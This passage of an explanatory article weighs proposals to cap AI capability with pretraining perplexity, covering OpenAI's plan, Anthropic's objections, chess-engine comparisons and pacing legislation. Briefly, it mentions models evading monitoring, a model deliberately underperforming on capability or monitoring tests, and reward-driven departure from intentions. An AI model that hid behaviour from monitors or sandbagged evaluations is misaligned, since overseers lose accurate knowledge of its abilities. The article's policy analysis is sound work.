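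On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the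 idea of linking each limit to a monitoring milestone, but it is fair about the current proposal, which doesn't restrict anyone until the limits have numbers.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

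The first is that it ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. The table compares four OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's internal capability index, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
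|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

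According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argues that a developer could game the measure by changing its training methods to worsen the loss, at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that doesn't use the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text, which includes words it never writes.

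His remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to depart from people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is another case of the proxy problem, because a flawed environment rewards something its designers didn't want.

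Comparing companies' models is difficult even when the companies are honest. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a 1,000-word passage the same probability, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,750, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.57. The second model would seem to be far past Pachocki's next window despite predicting the passage no better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. But companies also measure loss with their own code, so for now only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

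### The same yardstick applied to chess

Researchers have measured both how well chess engines predict human moves and how well they play, so chess offers a way to test whether prediction tracks capability. It does not across different kinds of engine. Maia-3 predicts human moves much better than the far stronger Stockfish does, so a limit on predictive accuracy would restrict Maia-3 long before Stockfish. Such a limit would never have stopped AlphaZero, an extreme case of what worries Kaplan, because AlphaZero gained its strength through reinforcement learning, without human examples.

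The experiments by Jacob and colleagues are closer to the case of o3 because they added search to an unchanged network. Search made Maia 1900 about 350 Elo points stronger in games against the network alone, but lowered its log-perplexity on human moves only from 1.44 to 1.42. A measure like Pachocki's tests the network without search, so it would give both versions the same 1.44. Chain-of-thought reasoning plays a similar role to search in language models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

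A developer could also easily worsen a chess model's log-perplexity on purpose. Suppose people in a given position choose among three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts exactly that. Its log-perplexity is 0.90. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens its predictions and raises its log-perplexity to 0.94. But the model's first choice stays the same, so a program that always plays that move loses no strength. An auditor could detect this trick by trying other temperatures. A gap that a developer deliberately left in the training data would be harder to correct for.

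Log-perplexity also has a minimum above zero, because people's choices vary. In the earlier example of players who split 40%, 30% and 30% among three moves, even a model that predicted those exact percentages would have a log-perplexity of 1.09. The minimum for text is unknown, which Pachocki lists among the difficulties of his proposal. A model close to the minimum might gain important abilities while its score barely changed.

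### How far this carries over to language models

The comparison with Stockfish is the least relevant to language models because they learn most of what they know by predicting people, which Stockfish was never trained to do. Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a limit on pretraining would eventually limit everything built on it.

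How well prediction tracks capability also depends on what the model has to predict. Predicting a beginner's next move mostly requires knowing beginners' habits, but Carlson's Matilda needed Stockfish's calculations to predict the strongest players better. Held-out code is more like the games of strong players, since most programmers are trying to write something that works. A model that can follow what a program does should therefore predict the next line better. So perplexity on code probably tracks capability better than move prediction does across chess engines.

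The lesson from search carries over much better. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. The scores then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. One commentator suspects that the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on. But the plateau is consistent with Anthropic's index scores, which rose while loss stayed nearly constant.

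Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether the test text was code, web pages or miscellaneous training data. If it held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap left other kinds of training as the only way to improve. Companies would then put more money and staff into those, so the slowdown might be smaller.

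Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect, and limiting perplexity has other advantages. Lorica notes that perplexity has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the computation, it can go further under a limit on computing power but not under a limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a concrete number. They consider it worthwhile but weaker than other plans for slowing AI development.

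One advantage of a perplexity limit over an engine's strength setting is that it is harder to reverse. Someone who lowers Stockfish's Skill Level or Maia's rating still has the full engine or network, and can turn the setting back up. A limit on pretraining applies before the stronger model exists, so no one can get that model by changing a setting. The limit does constrain capability, but only partly, because developers can still add reinforcement learning or give the model more time to reason.

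### Measuring more than one thing

Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability measure would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The monitoring measure is closer to the actual concern, since a moderately capable model that can hide its behavior may be more dangerous than a stronger one that can't. But a model that recognized a capability or monitoring test could perform badly on purpose. Loss is somewhat protected from this because it measures the pretrained network's predictions, before later training turns the network into an agent.

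Other proposals would limit the resources that go into AI development instead of the capability of the resulting systems. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting how much computing power companies spend on improving capabilities, while exempting some safety and product work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than exempt capabilities work by mistake, because companies would have a reason to relabel what they do. This approach doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but someone has to judge which activities count as capabilities work.

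*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a speed limit among his principles for legislation. The limit would be meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) covers the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. A legal limit on the pace of growth needs an agreed measure of capability even more than a voluntary limit does, because a company that disputes the measurement can take the government to court.
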